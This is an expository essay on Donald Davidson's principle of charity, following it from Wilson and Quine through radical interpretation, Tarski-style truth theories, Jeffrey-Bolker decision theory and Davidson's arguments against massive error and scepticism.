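# Davidson's Principle of Charity: Understanding Other Minds and Tolerating Alien Beliefs

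## What problem was the principle of charity meant to solve?

The principle of charity, as the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) understood it, is the rule that anyone trying to understand a speaker must count that speaker as largely right and largely reasonable. It concerns a problem shared by the philosophy of language and the philosophy of mind. We learn what people believe mainly from what they say, yet we often cannot tell what they are saying without some idea of what they believe. Davidson took the principle's name from Neil Wilson and much of its setting from Willard Van Orman Quine, but he claimed far more for it than either of them had.

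Tom Stern, in *How Should We Interpret Dead Philosophers?*, imagines arranging by message to meet a friend one weekend. She proposes "Saturday 4th October", but the 4th is a Tuesday and Saturday is the 1st. Most people would guess that she means Saturday, because otherwise she would have to believe that Tuesday falls on a weekend. They use her beliefs to work out her meaning, but they know what she believes about weekends mostly from other things she has said, taken in their usual sense. This circularity is harmless between people who share a language, because they always have plenty of words they already understand. Without those words, it is hard to see how anyone could start interpreting another person.

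Belief here means taking something to be so. It is one of the propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a content that a sentence can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of believing that there is eggplant for dinner and wanting there to be eggplant for dinner, which are two attitudes to the same content. The meaning of a sentence, as a given speaker uses it, is what it conveys about how things are. A sincere remark depends on both belief and meaning. Someone says "It is raining" because she believes that it is raining and takes the words to mean that it is. An observer who knows neither her language nor her beliefs can't tell from the remark alone whether she means rain and is right, or means snow and is badly mistaken about the weather.

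### A rule for names

Wilson came to the subject from metaphysics. In "Substances without Substrata" (1959), he wanted to get rid of "bare particulars", things considered apart from all their properties. Wilson thought that if Brutus had all of Caesar's properties and Caesar had all of Brutus's, the world would be exactly as it is. He needed an account of names that would explain away the appearance that this swap describes a different world. Siantonas (2023), a doctoral thesis on the history of the principle, describes how this led Wilson to ask what makes a name refer to a particular thing.

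In Wilson's example, a man called Charles has made just five statements about "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was assassinated on the Ides of March, overused the ablative absolute (a compressed Latin construction), and was married to Boadicea. The hearer understands every other word Charles uses but knows no Roman history. To find out whom Charles is talking about, the hearer should in principle go through every individual in the universe and see whom the statements fit. Nobody fits all five. Boadicea led a revolt against Rome about a century after Julius Caesar's death, so her husband satisfies one statement and Julius Caesar satisfies the other four. Wilson's rule, which he called the Principle of Charity, is to pick the individual who makes the largest number of Charles's statements true. By that rule, Charles's "Caesar" is Julius Caesar, and Charles is wrong about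 the marriage.

Under Wilson's rule, only the truth of Charles's sentences matters. As Siantonas points out, the example allows that Charles memorised eight sentences in his youth, half of them false, and has luckily forgotten most of the false ones. He would still be talking about Julius Caesar. Wilson also meant the rule as more than a way to guess what a name refers to. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, stresses that Wilson was asking how words "hook up to things", and that on his answer Julius Caesar is the referent *because* he fits best.

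Wilson offered no direct argument for this. The natural defence is that use fixes meaning, and Charles has been using the name to speak of a man who did most of these things. The natural objection comes from Saul Kripke, who argued that we could still refer to the logician Gödel by "Gödel" even if everything we believed about him were false of him and true of somebody else. Jackman, who defends a descendant of Wilson's rule, answers in part by giving up the simple count. He gives more weight to the beliefs a speaker would abandon last, and he takes the sum over the speaker's whole language, since the best fit for one name may make other words fit worse.

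Wilson's example is too simple to illustrate the circle of belief and meaning, whatever its merits for names. The hearer already understands "conquered", "crossed" and "wife", and has only one word left to interpret.

### A language with no dictionary

In *Translation and Meaning*, the second chapter of *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) considered a case in which all the other words are unknown too. He imagined a linguist among a people whose language no outsider has ever learned, with no interpreter and no related language to help. He called the linguist's task radical translation. The linguist's only evidence is what happens around the speakers and how they behave, including what they say. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

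Waiting for further remarks is a poor way to test the guess. Suppose the language has separate one-word sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Someone who volunteers the word for rabbit does not also volunteer the word for animal, so the linguist never learns that both apply. The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in different situations and note whether the speaker agrees. This requires knowing the words for "yes" and "no", which the linguist has not yet learned. Quine's linguist keeps hearing "Evet" and "Yok" and cannot tell which is which, so he repeats people's own remarks back to them. If they mostly answer "Evet", then "Evet" probably means "yes". This remains a working hypothesis, which the linguist may drop if all the later work goes badly.

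Once the linguist can recognize the speakers' "yes" and "no", he can establish what Quine called the stimulus meaning of a sentence, which consists of the sensory stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt dissent. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning. But a word for brief stages in the life of a rabbit would draw assent on the same occasions, so the match doesn't settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to rabbit stages. Quine concluded that translation manuals could conflict with one another and still fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, a thesis known as the indeterminacy of translation.

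The principle of charity first comes up in translating logical words. A native expression counts as "not" if adding it to a short sentence turns assent into dissent and dissent into assent. It counts as "and" if speakers accept the compound just when they accept each part. Suppose a translation has these speakers accepting statements of the form "p and not p". The French theorist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl had once credited some peoples with a "prelogical mentality", a doctrine he eventually gave up. Quine thought the idea was absurd, because the words translated as "and" and "not" would fail the tests for those meanings. Careless translation can make anyone sound as odd as the translator likes. English speakers already make the same allowance for one another. If a friend answers a question with "Yes and no", we suppose that she has heard two questions in it, not that she is affirming and denying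 the same thing.

Quine's maxim is therefore that when an assertion looks startlingly false, the reason is probably a hidden difference of language, because silliness in the speaker, "beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". He refers to Wilson's principle in a footnote to this passage.

Siantonas likens this reasoning to Hume's argument about miracles, in which one weighs two unlikely things and accepts the less unlikely. A whole people is less likely to get elementary logic wrong than one linguist is to make mistakes in a hard job. Jackman similarly reads the maxim as a rule of thumb for investigating facts about meaning that do not depend on the maxim, and so as quite different from Wilson's principle. These readings fit the remark about silliness, but they do not fit another argument Quine made on the same pages. He argued that someone who drops a law of logic leaves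 words like "and" and "all" with no settled use, so that their old meanings are gone. If that is right, it is impossible, not just unlikely, for any translation to reveal a people who reject logic wholesale, however surprising the evidence. Davidson's principle is closer to this argument than to the one about likelihood.

### From a translator's maxim to a condition on thought

Davidson changed both what the interpreter was supposed to produce and the status of the principle. A translation manual pairs the sentences of one language with those of another, but someone can know the pairs without understanding either language. A person with no German or Turkish could learn from a manual that "Es regnet" goes with "Yağmur yağıyor" and not know that either is about rain. So Davidson wanted interpreters to state the conditions under which sentences are true. For example, "Es regnet" is true in German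 if and only if it is raining. A statement of this form, called a T-sentence, connects the German words with the weather. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how a finite set of rules could generate a T-sentence for each of the infinitely many sentences of a formal language, and Davidson hoped to do the same for the languages people speak.

Another difference, as Lepore and Ludwig point out in *Davidson*, is that Quine matched sentences to patterns of stimulation at the speaker's sense organs, whereas Davidson matched them to events in the world, such as the rain or the rabbit. Radical interpretation is Davidson's term for working out meanings and beliefs together from observations like these, with no prior knowledge of either.

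Davidson's bolder change was to the principle's standing. Wilson had a rule for names and Quine a maxim for translators, but Davidson held that nothing could have beliefs, or say anything, unless an interpreter could find it largely consistent and largely right. In "Expressing Evaluations", a 1984 lecture reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004), he first calls charity a policy, then withdraws the word because a policy might be exchanged for another that also works, and he thought no other would. He also thought that the agreement between speaker and interpreter was "something built into the concepts of belief, desire, and meaning" rather than a lucky accident.

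Davidson's reason is that what a belief is about depends on the believer's other beliefs. Siantonas gives the example of someone who says "There is milk in the fridge". She may well be mistaken, but to understand her as mistaken about milk and a fridge, we have to credit her with some true beliefs, such as that the house has a fridge, that fridges are cold inside, and that milk needs to be kept cold. Without enough of these beliefs, there would be little to make her remark a remark about milk. Ignoring Quine's maxim leads to a bad translation, but on Davidson's view, an interpreter who ignores charity altogether can't treat the noises as speech at all.

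The principle also became more detailed over time. The encyclopedia article *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* quotes Davidson's 1970 statement that a good theory of other people shows them, by our own standards, to be consistent, mostly right in their beliefs, and "lover[s] of the good". He later separated two requirements. Coherence requires the interpreter to find a speaker's attitudes logically consistent and reasonably ordered. Correspondence requires the interpreter to assume that the things a speaker reacts to, such as a passing rabbit, are the ones she would react to herself if she were in his place.

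Jackman objects that combining truth and rationality in this way hides what was distinctive about Wilson's rule. Interpreters use assumptions about rationality to help decide which sentences a speaker accepts, while Wilson's rule takes the accepted sentences as given and is used to decide what they are about. This seems historically correct. But Wilson could separate these questions because Charles's hearer knew nearly all of Charles's language. An interpreter who knows none of the speaker's language has to answer both at once.

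### Charity, kindness and fair argument

In seminars and opinion columns, "be charitable" usually refers to argumentative charity rather than Davidson's principle. Stevens, in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, defines argumentative charity as interpreting an opponent's arguments as offering stronger rather than weaker reasons, where the wording and background make that plausible. *Charity Principles in Philosophical Argumentation* (2025) treats it as a family of pragmatic rules for reconstructing arguments. People can choose whether to follow such rules. A lawyer may pick the weakest reading of the other side's brief and still understand every word of it, and she must understand the words before she can rank the readings. Argumentative charity therefore applies only after Davidson's principle has helped the reader understand the text. *A New Approach to Charity* suggests that the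 debating rule may be accepted partly because interpretive charity is prominent elsewhere. That would not justify the rule, because a condition on understanding speech does not by itself show that anyone should give an opponent the strongest reading.

In an interview with the philosopher Ernie Lepore, Davidson conceded that "charity" was a misnomer, since the principle is the condition for understanding people at all and has nothing to do with being kind to them. In "Expressing Evaluations" he calls it "rational accommodation", which means fitting one's own sentences to another person's words and attitudes so that the person's speech and behaviour become intelligible. The resulting interpretation may be unflattering, but Davidson says there that we must find a good deal of rationality in the whole pattern before we can judge a particular belief foolish or false. In Wilson's example, Charles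 makes a bad mistake involving Boadicea, and we can tell whom he is talking about from his four true statements.

### Davidson and his essays

Davidson came to these questions late. He studied literature and classics at Harvard, served in the US Navy during the Second World War, and in 1949 completed a dissertation on Plato's *Philebus* that he later described as quite dull. When he moved to Stanford in 1951, he had, according to Lepore and Ludwig, no philosophical project of his own. Colleagues there drew him into decision theory, the formal study of choice, from which he learned how much structure a few simple concepts can yield under precise conditions. He also spent six months working through Tarski's long paper on truth.

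In 1958–59 Quine came to a research centre at Stanford with *Word and Object* in manuscript. Davidson had a term free and spent it reading the book over and over, trying to understand it. He later told Lepore that his own approach came from slowly combining what he thought was good in Quine with what he had found in Tarski.

Davidson was 46 when "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) made him well known. He said he had been very inhibited about publishing before then. He later held posts at Princeton, Rockefeller University and Chicago, and worked at Berkeley from 1981 until his death. He developed his philosophy over several decades in short, dense essays, many of which presuppose the others.

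In "Truth and Meaning" (1967), Davidson proposed that a theory of truth could serve as a theory of meaning. "Radical Interpretation" (1973) and "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974) explain how to test such a theory on an actual speaker. He worked for seven years on "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), in which he attacked the idea of minds too different from ours to understand. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983) he used charity to argue against scepticism, and in "Expressing Evaluations" he extended it to values. "Turing's Test" (1990) is about what it would take for a computer to think.

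According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's general influence has waned over the past decade or more. Philosophers still work on the principle of charity, however. In December 2025, the journal *Topoi* published an *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Principle of Charity* by Sultanescu, Abreu and Belleri (2025).

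## How does an interpreter get from behaviour to meanings and beliefs?

Davidson's interpreter starts without a dictionary and has to work out both what a speaker's sentences mean and what the speaker believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Davidson wanted to set out what a person would need to know to understand a speaker, and that he made no claim about whether listeners store that knowledge in their minds. He did not mean the procedure to describe what goes on in people's heads when they listen.

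### Sentences held true

The interpreter needs evidence that she can collect before she understands a word. Quine's linguist recorded the behaviour of assent and dissent. Davidson preferred the attitude that sincere assent expresses, which he called holding true. A speaker holds a sentence true when he accepts it as true, so a liar can assent to a sentence without holding it true. But we can often recognise the attitude without knowing what the sentence means. A tourist who speaks no Hungarian can overhear an argument in it and tell that one person accepts something the other rejects.

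Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, called a person's holding a sentence true "the vector of two forces", namely what he takes the sentence to mean and what he believes. An interpreter who knows only that he holds the sentence true can't work out either one, but an interpreter who also knows one of them can work out the other.

Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, spells out the same reasoning for speech. If we know that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true and know what it means, we can infer that he believes it is raining. If we know instead that he holds the sentence true because he believes it is raining, we can infer what it means. The radical interpreter knows neither the belief nor the meaning, but charity lets her assume that his beliefs roughly match the facts around him, and from that she can infer what the sentence means.

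We make choices of this kind in our own language too. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have a small second mast behind the main one, but on a yawl it stands further back, behind the rudder post. The remark fits two explanations. Your companion may use "yawl" in the usual way and falsely believe that this boat is one, or he may see correctly where the mast is and use "yawl" for boats like this one. Davidson thinks that if your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, the unusual meaning is the more plausible explanation.

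In "What Thought Requires" (2001), Davidson discusses a learner who looks at a bull and says, "That's a cow." She may be misapplying the concept of a cow, or correctly applying a concept that covers both cows and bulls. Davidson thought that her use of that one sentence couldn't show which. The clues come from how she connects it with other sentences, for instance whether she treats "That's an udder" as a reason for saying "That's a cow".

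### A theory of truth for two sentences

If meaning shows up in the connections between sentences, the interpreter needs a way to keep track of them. Davidson took it from Tarski's work on truth. Consider a fragment of German with only two sentences, "Schnee ist weiss" and "Gras ist weiss". An interpreter writing in English can cover it with three rules:

1. "Schnee" refers to snow.
2. "Gras" refers to grass.
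3. A name followed by "ist weiss" makes a true sentence if and only if the name refers to something white.

Rules 1 and 3 together give the T-sentence "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Rules 2 and 3 give "'Gras ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is white". German speakers accept the first German sentence and reject the second, but the rules give truth conditions for both. We can add a fourth rule: two sentences joined by "und" make a true sentence if and only if both are true. The four rules then cover infinitely many sentences, because speakers can keep joining sentences with "und". Real languages are much harder to fit to this pattern, and Davidson wrote several essays on difficult constructions such as reported speech and adverbs.

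Tarski took sameness of meaning for granted and used it to define truth, so he could require the right-hand side of each T-sentence to translate the sentence named on the left. A radical interpreter cannot use that test because she has no translation yet. Davidson therefore required only that the T-sentences be true, taking truth for granted and using it to explain meaning.

The weaker requirement seems to allow absurd interpretations. "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is a true statement, because the German sentence is true and grass is green. An interpreter could even build a whole theory around this mistake, taking "Schnee" to refer to grass, "Gras" to refer to snow, and "ist weiss" to apply to green things. Her T-sentence for the other German sentence would be "'Gras ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is green", which is also true, because both sides are false.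 If the language contained only these two sentences, her theory would pass every test.

A theory that pairs "Schnee ist weiss" with "grass is green" fails once it has to cover more of the language. German speakers accept "Das ist Schnee" when they point at snow and reject it when they point at a lawn. Part of Davidson's answer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that words recur in many sentences, so a wrong guess about one word causes errors elsewhere. Another part is that T-sentences must hold as laws, which means they must also cover situations that never arise. If soot turned all the world's snow black, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false in German even if grass were still green.

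If T-sentences are laws that observation could refute, then Tarski's rules also can no longer serve as a definition of "true in German", because observation cannot refute a definition. Davidson (1996), in *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth*, proposed leaving out the last step, in which Tarski turned his rules into a definition. The interpreter then uses her ordinary notion of truth to check whether the rules fit what a particular group of people say.

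### Finding "not" before finding "rabbit"

The interpreter first applies coherence, the half of charity that concerns consistency. She looks for expressions that behave like "not", "and" and "all", using tests like Quine's. Suppose that adding "mo" to "Gavagai" always reverses a speaker's answer. The interpreter will read "mo" as "not". If he accepted "Gavagai" and "Gavagai mo" together half the time, she would have no reason to think that "mo" negated anything. She can recognise his word for "not" only by assuming that he mostly avoids contradicting himself, so she can't check his consistency first.

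This gives her some of the structure of the language before she knows what any of it is about. She may be confident that "Gavagai mo" denies "Gavagai" without knowing that either sentence is about rabbits.

Coherence doesn't require perfect logic. As Ludwig points out, the logician Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent, but nobody thinks this made him irrational, because the contradiction was so hard to find. Holding on to a contradiction after noticing it would be much worse. So the interpreter can attribute hidden inconsistencies to a speaker fairly freely, but needs a special reason to attribute obvious ones.

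### Twenty occasions

The interpreter uses correspondence, the half of charity that concerns truth, to learn what the speaker's sentences are about. Ludwig finds three versions of it in Davidson's writing: that speakers largely agree with their interpreter, that most of the sentences they hold true are true, and that most of their beliefs are true, particularly those their surroundings prompt. He argues that only the third version helps the interpreter. If a speaker's beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true, whatever regularly prompts a belief is probably what the belief is about. The interpreter should therefore concentrate on sentences that the speaker accepts in some situations and not in others. He accepts a sentence like "2 + 2 = 4" in any situation, so she can't match it with anything particular in his surroundings.

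Her reasoning then has three stages. She notes that a speaker held "Gavagai" true at noon on Saturday, with a rabbit in view. After enough such cases, she generalises that speakers of this language hold "Gavagai" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. From this she infers a T-sentence: "Gavagai", spoken by someone at a given time, is true if and only if a rabbit is visible to that person then. The principle of charity justifies this last step, from what speakers hold true to what is true.

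Actual answers would rarely match so neatly. In an invented case, an interpreter asks a speaker "Gavagai?" on twenty occasions, ten of them with a rabbit in view. The speaker says yes on nine of those ten. On the other ten, he says no nine times and yes once, at dusk, to a stone shaped like a rabbit. No such stone is present on any other occasion. The table shows how often his answers would be right under each of three possible meanings of "Gavagai".

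| Suppose "Gavagai" means | Right when he says yes | Right when he says no | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rabbit is in view | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| No rabbit is in view | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 20 |
| A rabbit or a rabbit-shaped stone is in view | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The twenty answers do not strictly rule out the reading "No rabbit is in view". The speaker could mean that and be wrong eighteen times. He would have overlooked a rabbit in front of him and said yes nine times, and said no, implying that there was a rabbit, nine times when there was none. The interpreter rejects this reading only because it would make the speaker wrong so often about whether a rabbit is in view.

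If the interpreter simply wanted as much agreement as possible, she would choose "a rabbit or a rabbit-shaped stone" as the meaning of "Gavagai". She could even account for the one rabbit the speaker missed. If it was crouching in long grass, she could take "Gavagai" to mean that he can see either a rabbit that isn't crouching in long grass or a rabbit-shaped stone, which would make him right all twenty times. She could adjust the meanings of his words in the same way to fit each future mistake, and he would never be wrong about anything. Statisticians call the equivalent fault overfitting.

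Davidson sometimes spoke of maximising agreement, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls misleading. But in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, he wrote of interpreting in a way that "optimizes agreement", with room for "explicable error". The interpreter should make speakers right as far as she can, but she should also consider simplicity, the likely effects of a speaker's upbringing, and what she knows about how people go wrong. Bad light is a familiar cause of mistakes, and the stone might have fooled her too. She can explain both of the speaker's errors, so they give her little reason to reject the plain reading. If she adopted the reading that includes the stone, she would wonder why anyone would want a word for such a mixed class. She might change her mind if she learned that the villagers carve stone rabbits and call them by the same name as live ones.

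She can also walk him over to the stone the next morning and ask again. If he now says no, he was probably mistaken the day before. If he still says yes, the mixed reading looks better. Davidson gave this kind of correction a large role in "What Thought Requires". He thought a person has really mastered the difference between believing truly and believing falsely once he can say or think things like "I thought it was an oasis".

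Another difficulty is that "Gavagai" could be about patterns of light reaching the speaker's eyes, which may match his answers better than rabbits do. The stone at dusk sent him rabbit-like light, and the rabbit in the grass did not. Davidson answers in the same essay that the interpreter should look for the nearest cause she and the speaker share. Different light reaches each of them, and different nerves fire, but they are looking at the same rabbit. Choosing the rabbit also leaves room for the speaker to be wrong, since his eyes can respond as they do to rabbits when there isn't one.

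### Revising the whole

Whether a speaker holds a sentence true usually does not vary with the speaker's immediate surroundings. To interpret sentences of this kind, the interpreter has to break the sentences she has already matched to circumstances into words and see where the same words recur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rest as a process of mutual adjustment. She uses her provisional meanings to work out more of the speaker's beliefs, corrects some meanings in light of those beliefs, and continues until further changes bring no improvement.

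Suppose her rules lead her to read one of the sentences he holds true as "Rabbits lay eggs". He may have a false belief about rabbits, the word she reads as "eggs" may also cover live young, or she may be wrong about "gavagai". Reinterpreting either word affects the T-sentences for every other sentence containing it. If he also uses the "eggs" word for kittens, she will probably revise her interpretation of it. If he uses it only for what birds and snakes lay, and has never seen a rabbit's nest, she will probably conclude that he is mistaken about rabbits.

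The procedure can end in disagreement, and Davidson said that its purpose was to make "meaningful disagreement possible". The interpreter can credit the speaker with a false belief about how rabbits reproduce only because she has already found him mostly right, and so established that he is talking about rabbits.

### Starting from preferences

Yes-or-no answers show whether a speaker accepts a sentence, but they don't show how confident he is or what would change his mind. This matters most for sentences about things nobody can point to. Rabinowicz's *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* quotes Davidson's example of a speaker who becomes confident of the sentence an interpreter reads as "There is a patter on the roof". If she has guessed correctly, he should also become more confident of the one she reads as "It is raining". By tracking what he treats as evidence for what, she can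 go on to interpret more theoretical sentences. She needs to know his degrees of belief to do this, and she also needs to know what he wants to understand what he does. From the late 1970s, Davidson tried to work out meanings, degrees of belief and desires solely from which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true.

Davidson modelled his approach on a method that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1903–1930) had devised for a similar problem. People's choices depend on how likely they think various outcomes are and how much they want them. Someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain, or may just hate getting wet. Ramsey showed how to work out both expectations and desires from a person's choices between gambles.

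Suppose Anna prefers a holiday to a book. She doesn't care whether a coin toss gives her the holiday on heads and the book on tails, or the other way round, so she must think heads and tails equally likely. An interpreter can set the value of the book at 0 and the holiday at 100. A bicycle that she likes exactly as much as this gamble then has a value of 50, and a piano that she likes exactly as much as an even chance of the bicycle or the holiday has a value of 75. The interpreter can then offer her the holiday if a certain horse wins and the book if it loses. If she finds this offer exactly as attractive as the piano, her degree of belief that the horse will win is 0.75.

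The method works only if Anna's preferences are coherent, because no set of values could fit preferences that run in a circle. As Ludwig explains, someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A would pay a penny for each swap and never stop swapping.

Davidson could not use gambles as his evidence. To choose between them, Anna has to understand an offer like "the holiday if the horse wins, the book if it loses", and an interpreter who doesn't speak her language can't make her that offer. Davidson instead used a version of decision theory developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which needs no gambles and starts from preferences about which propositions should be true. Rabinowicz points out that this theory was useful to Davidson because the objects of preference can be anything that one can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Davidson replaced the propositions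 with sentences, including ones that the interpreter does not yet understand.

In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a sentence is an average of the desirabilities of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is. A sentence that is bound to be true, such as "It will be dry tomorrow or it won't", tells nobody anything new, and we can set its desirability at 0. For any sentence *s*, then:

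probability of *s* × desirability of *s* + probability of not-*s* × desirability of not-*s* = 0

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the desirabilities determine them. Suppose that for someone planning a picnic, "It will be dry tomorrow" has a desirability of +10 and its negation has a desirability of −30. The probability of dry weather must be 0.75, because 0.75 × 10 and 0.25 × 30 are equal. She already expects a dry day, so hearing that it will be dry is only mildly good news, while hearing that it won't be is very bad news.

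Rabinowicz divides Davidson's account of interpretation into three stages. The interpreter first identifies the speaker's logical connectives. She then works out how strongly he believes and desires the truth of sentences whose meaning she doesn't know. She might discover that he is 75 per cent confident of a sentence and would be very sorry to find it false, without knowing that it is about the weather. She brings in charity only at the third stage, when she looks at how his confidence varies with his surroundings. Once she knows what the sentences mean, she also knows what he believes and wants.

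For the first stage, Davidson proposed in 1979 that the interpreter find the speaker's expression for "one or the other but not both". He assumed that anyone who prefers *p* to *q* will rank "exactly one of *p* and *q*" between them. The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger showed him that this is false. Rabinowicz gives a case with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 2 and 3, which we can think of as prizes in a draw. "You win the 0 or the 2" has an average value of 1, and "You win the 0 or the 3" has an average value of 1.5. Exactly one of these sentences is true if you win the 2 or the 3, which has an average value of 2.5, so "exactly one" ranks above both.

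In 1980 Davidson settled on "not both", from which logicians can define all the other connectives of this kind. "Not both *p* and *p*" amounts to "not *p*", and the equation above shows that if *p* is better than a certainty, its negation can't be. So the interpreter can look for an expression that has this effect on the speaker's preferences. Rabinowicz replies that "It is improbable that both" could pass the same test. He thinks the interpreter could handle this by trying a reading and checking whether the rest of the interpretation works. She would find the connectives much more easily if she also knew which sentences the speaker holds true, and Rabinowicz finds it unclear why Davidson wanted to do without that evidence.

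Rabinowicz's more serious objection is mathematical. Bolker and Jeffrey's theorem applies only to a set of propositions too large for even an infinite list to include them all. The sentences of any human language would fit on such a list, because people build them from a finite vocabulary, so the theorem no longer applies when sentences replace propositions. Rabinowicz allows that approximate results might be enough, but someone would have to prove that a language's sentences yield them, and he says that Davidson never took up the question. The objection seems decisive against any claim that the theorem gives exact degrees of belief from preferences between sentences. It does less harm to the general approach, because an interpreter who could place a speaker's confidence in rain only between 0.7 and 0.8 could still notice that a patter on the roof raises it.

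Real people also fall short of the theory's standards of consistency. Davidson conceded this in "What Thought Requires", but added that experiments show few absurd departures from the theory. People seldom risk their lives for a small reward, and they will pay a lot for a good chance at a large prize. In his 1996 paper, Davidson found the complexity of the combined theory reassuring, because the more structure an interpreter requires a speaker's behaviour to have, the more she can learn from a few scattered observations.

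### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson expected that more than one theory would fit the speaker's behaviour, even with all this structure. Quine had noticed that wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a stage in the life of a rabbit. An interpreter can take a word to refer to either one if she adjusts how she reads words like "same" and "two". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Davidson left less room for such alternatives than Quine did, partly because a theory like Tarski's requires the interpreter to find the structure of formal logic in the language.

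Beliefs and meanings can also compensate for each other. In practice, a few questions would probably settle whether your companion was wrong about the boat or just used "yawl" differently. But his answers would be more sentences he holds true, and an interpreter could reinterpret those too. Davidson concluded that when other people think differently from us, no general principle or evidence can force us to attribute the difference to their beliefs rather than their concepts.

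Quine inferred that there is no fact of the matter about what people mean. Davidson compared the different adequate theories of a speaker to temperature scales. Water at 20 degrees Celsius is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and both readings are correct. A rise of 10 degrees Celsius is always a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit, and both scales put things in the same order from cold to hot. For Davidson, the facts about meaning similarly consist in the pattern shared by all adequate theories of a speaker.

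The comparison with temperature scales is not exact, because nobody has a formula for converting one interpretation of a person into another, as there is for converting Celsius into Fahrenheit. Readings of 20°C and 68°F also don't conflict, whereas two interpreters seem to if one thinks that your companion has a false belief about the boat and the other thinks that his belief is true. Davidson could answer that a sentence is true only relative to a language, and that the interpreters take the companion to be speaking slightly different languages. Each interpretation works only as a whole. Someone who combined the unusual meaning, on which "yawl" means a ketch, with the false belief that the boat is a yawl would expect him not to call it a "yawl", but he did.

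## Could a mind be mostly wrong, or too alien to understand?

An interpreter who follows Davidson's procedure will find speakers mostly right by her own standards, because the procedure rules out any other result. Davidson concluded from this that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false, and that nobody could think in concepts wholly alien to ours. One can accept his account of interpretation and still reject both conclusions about minds.

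### Why a false belief needs true ones

Philosophers who discuss massive error often imagine a brain in a vat, kept alive outside the body and connected to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. The brain believes that it is walking in a wood, and it seems to be wrong about that and almost everything else. Pritchard (2013) explains in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism* that the sceptic then asks how we could know that we aren't in the same position. Davidson allowed that any one of our beliefs might be false, but he denied that most of them could be false together. He also admitted that there is no useful way to count beliefs, so "most" is only a rough term.

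One of his arguments starts from the way beliefs depend on each other:

1. A belief is about a particular thing only if the believer has many other beliefs about that thing.
2. Most of these other beliefs must be true.
3. So a person can have a false belief about something only by having many true beliefs about it.

The example of the milk in the fridge shows the appeal of the first premise, but the second is harder to defend. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson wondered whether ancient people who thought the earth was flat had a belief about the earth, if they didn't know that it was a large, cool, solid body circling a hot star. Surely they did, since they walked on it and dug it, and could have pointed at the ground if anyone had asked what was flat. They had some true beliefs about it, but their thoughts seem to have been about the earth more because of their contact with it than because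 of how many true things they could have said.

Beliefs can support one another and still be false, as the sentences of a novel can. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) concedes that we can imagine endless consistent descriptions that do not describe our world. The interdependence of beliefs may show that they come in large numbers, but something else has to connect them with the world.

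### Green lights and rabbits

In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), Davidson argued that causes connect our beliefs to the world. He first rejected the traditional idea that our senses give us evidence for our beliefs. Suppose a woman sees a green light flash and believes that one is flashing. Davidson says that her sensation causes the belief but cannot justify it, because a sensation isn't a claim and has no logical relation to one. If she appeals to her awareness of the sensation, then in his view she is appealing to another belief.

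Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, objects that a penguin can presumably be aware of white snow without believing anything about it. That seems right, though it leaves open how an awareness that makes no claim could support one. In any case, Davidson's positive argument doesn't depend on the answer. He wanted a reason for thinking that our beliefs are mostly true that did not consist of more evidence, and he looked for it in what beliefs are:

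1. A fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a person believes.
2. In the simplest cases, this interpreter has to take a belief to be about whatever regularly causes it.
3. So in the simplest cases, a belief really is about whatever regularly causes it.
4. A belief about its own regular cause is usually true.
5. So most of a person's simple beliefs about the world are true.

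Davidson held that if rabbits regularly cause a man to accept "Gavagai", then the sentence is about rabbits, and he is usually right when he accepts it. Quine had instead matched sentences to patterns of nerve stimulation. Davidson objected that two very different worlds could stimulate our nerves in exactly the same way, so on Quine's account we could understand each other perfectly and still be wrong about everything outside our skins.

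The fourth premise leaves room for mistakes like the one about the stone at dusk. But it applies only to sentences that people accept or reject as their surroundings change. A community might have hundreds of beliefs about river spirits, none of them caused by a river spirit. The words in those beliefs may get their meanings from plainer sentences about rivers and angry neighbours, but that doesn't make the beliefs true. The argument supports only Davidson's more careful claim, which Pritchard quotes, that most of our "plainest beliefs about what exists in the world" cannot be false.

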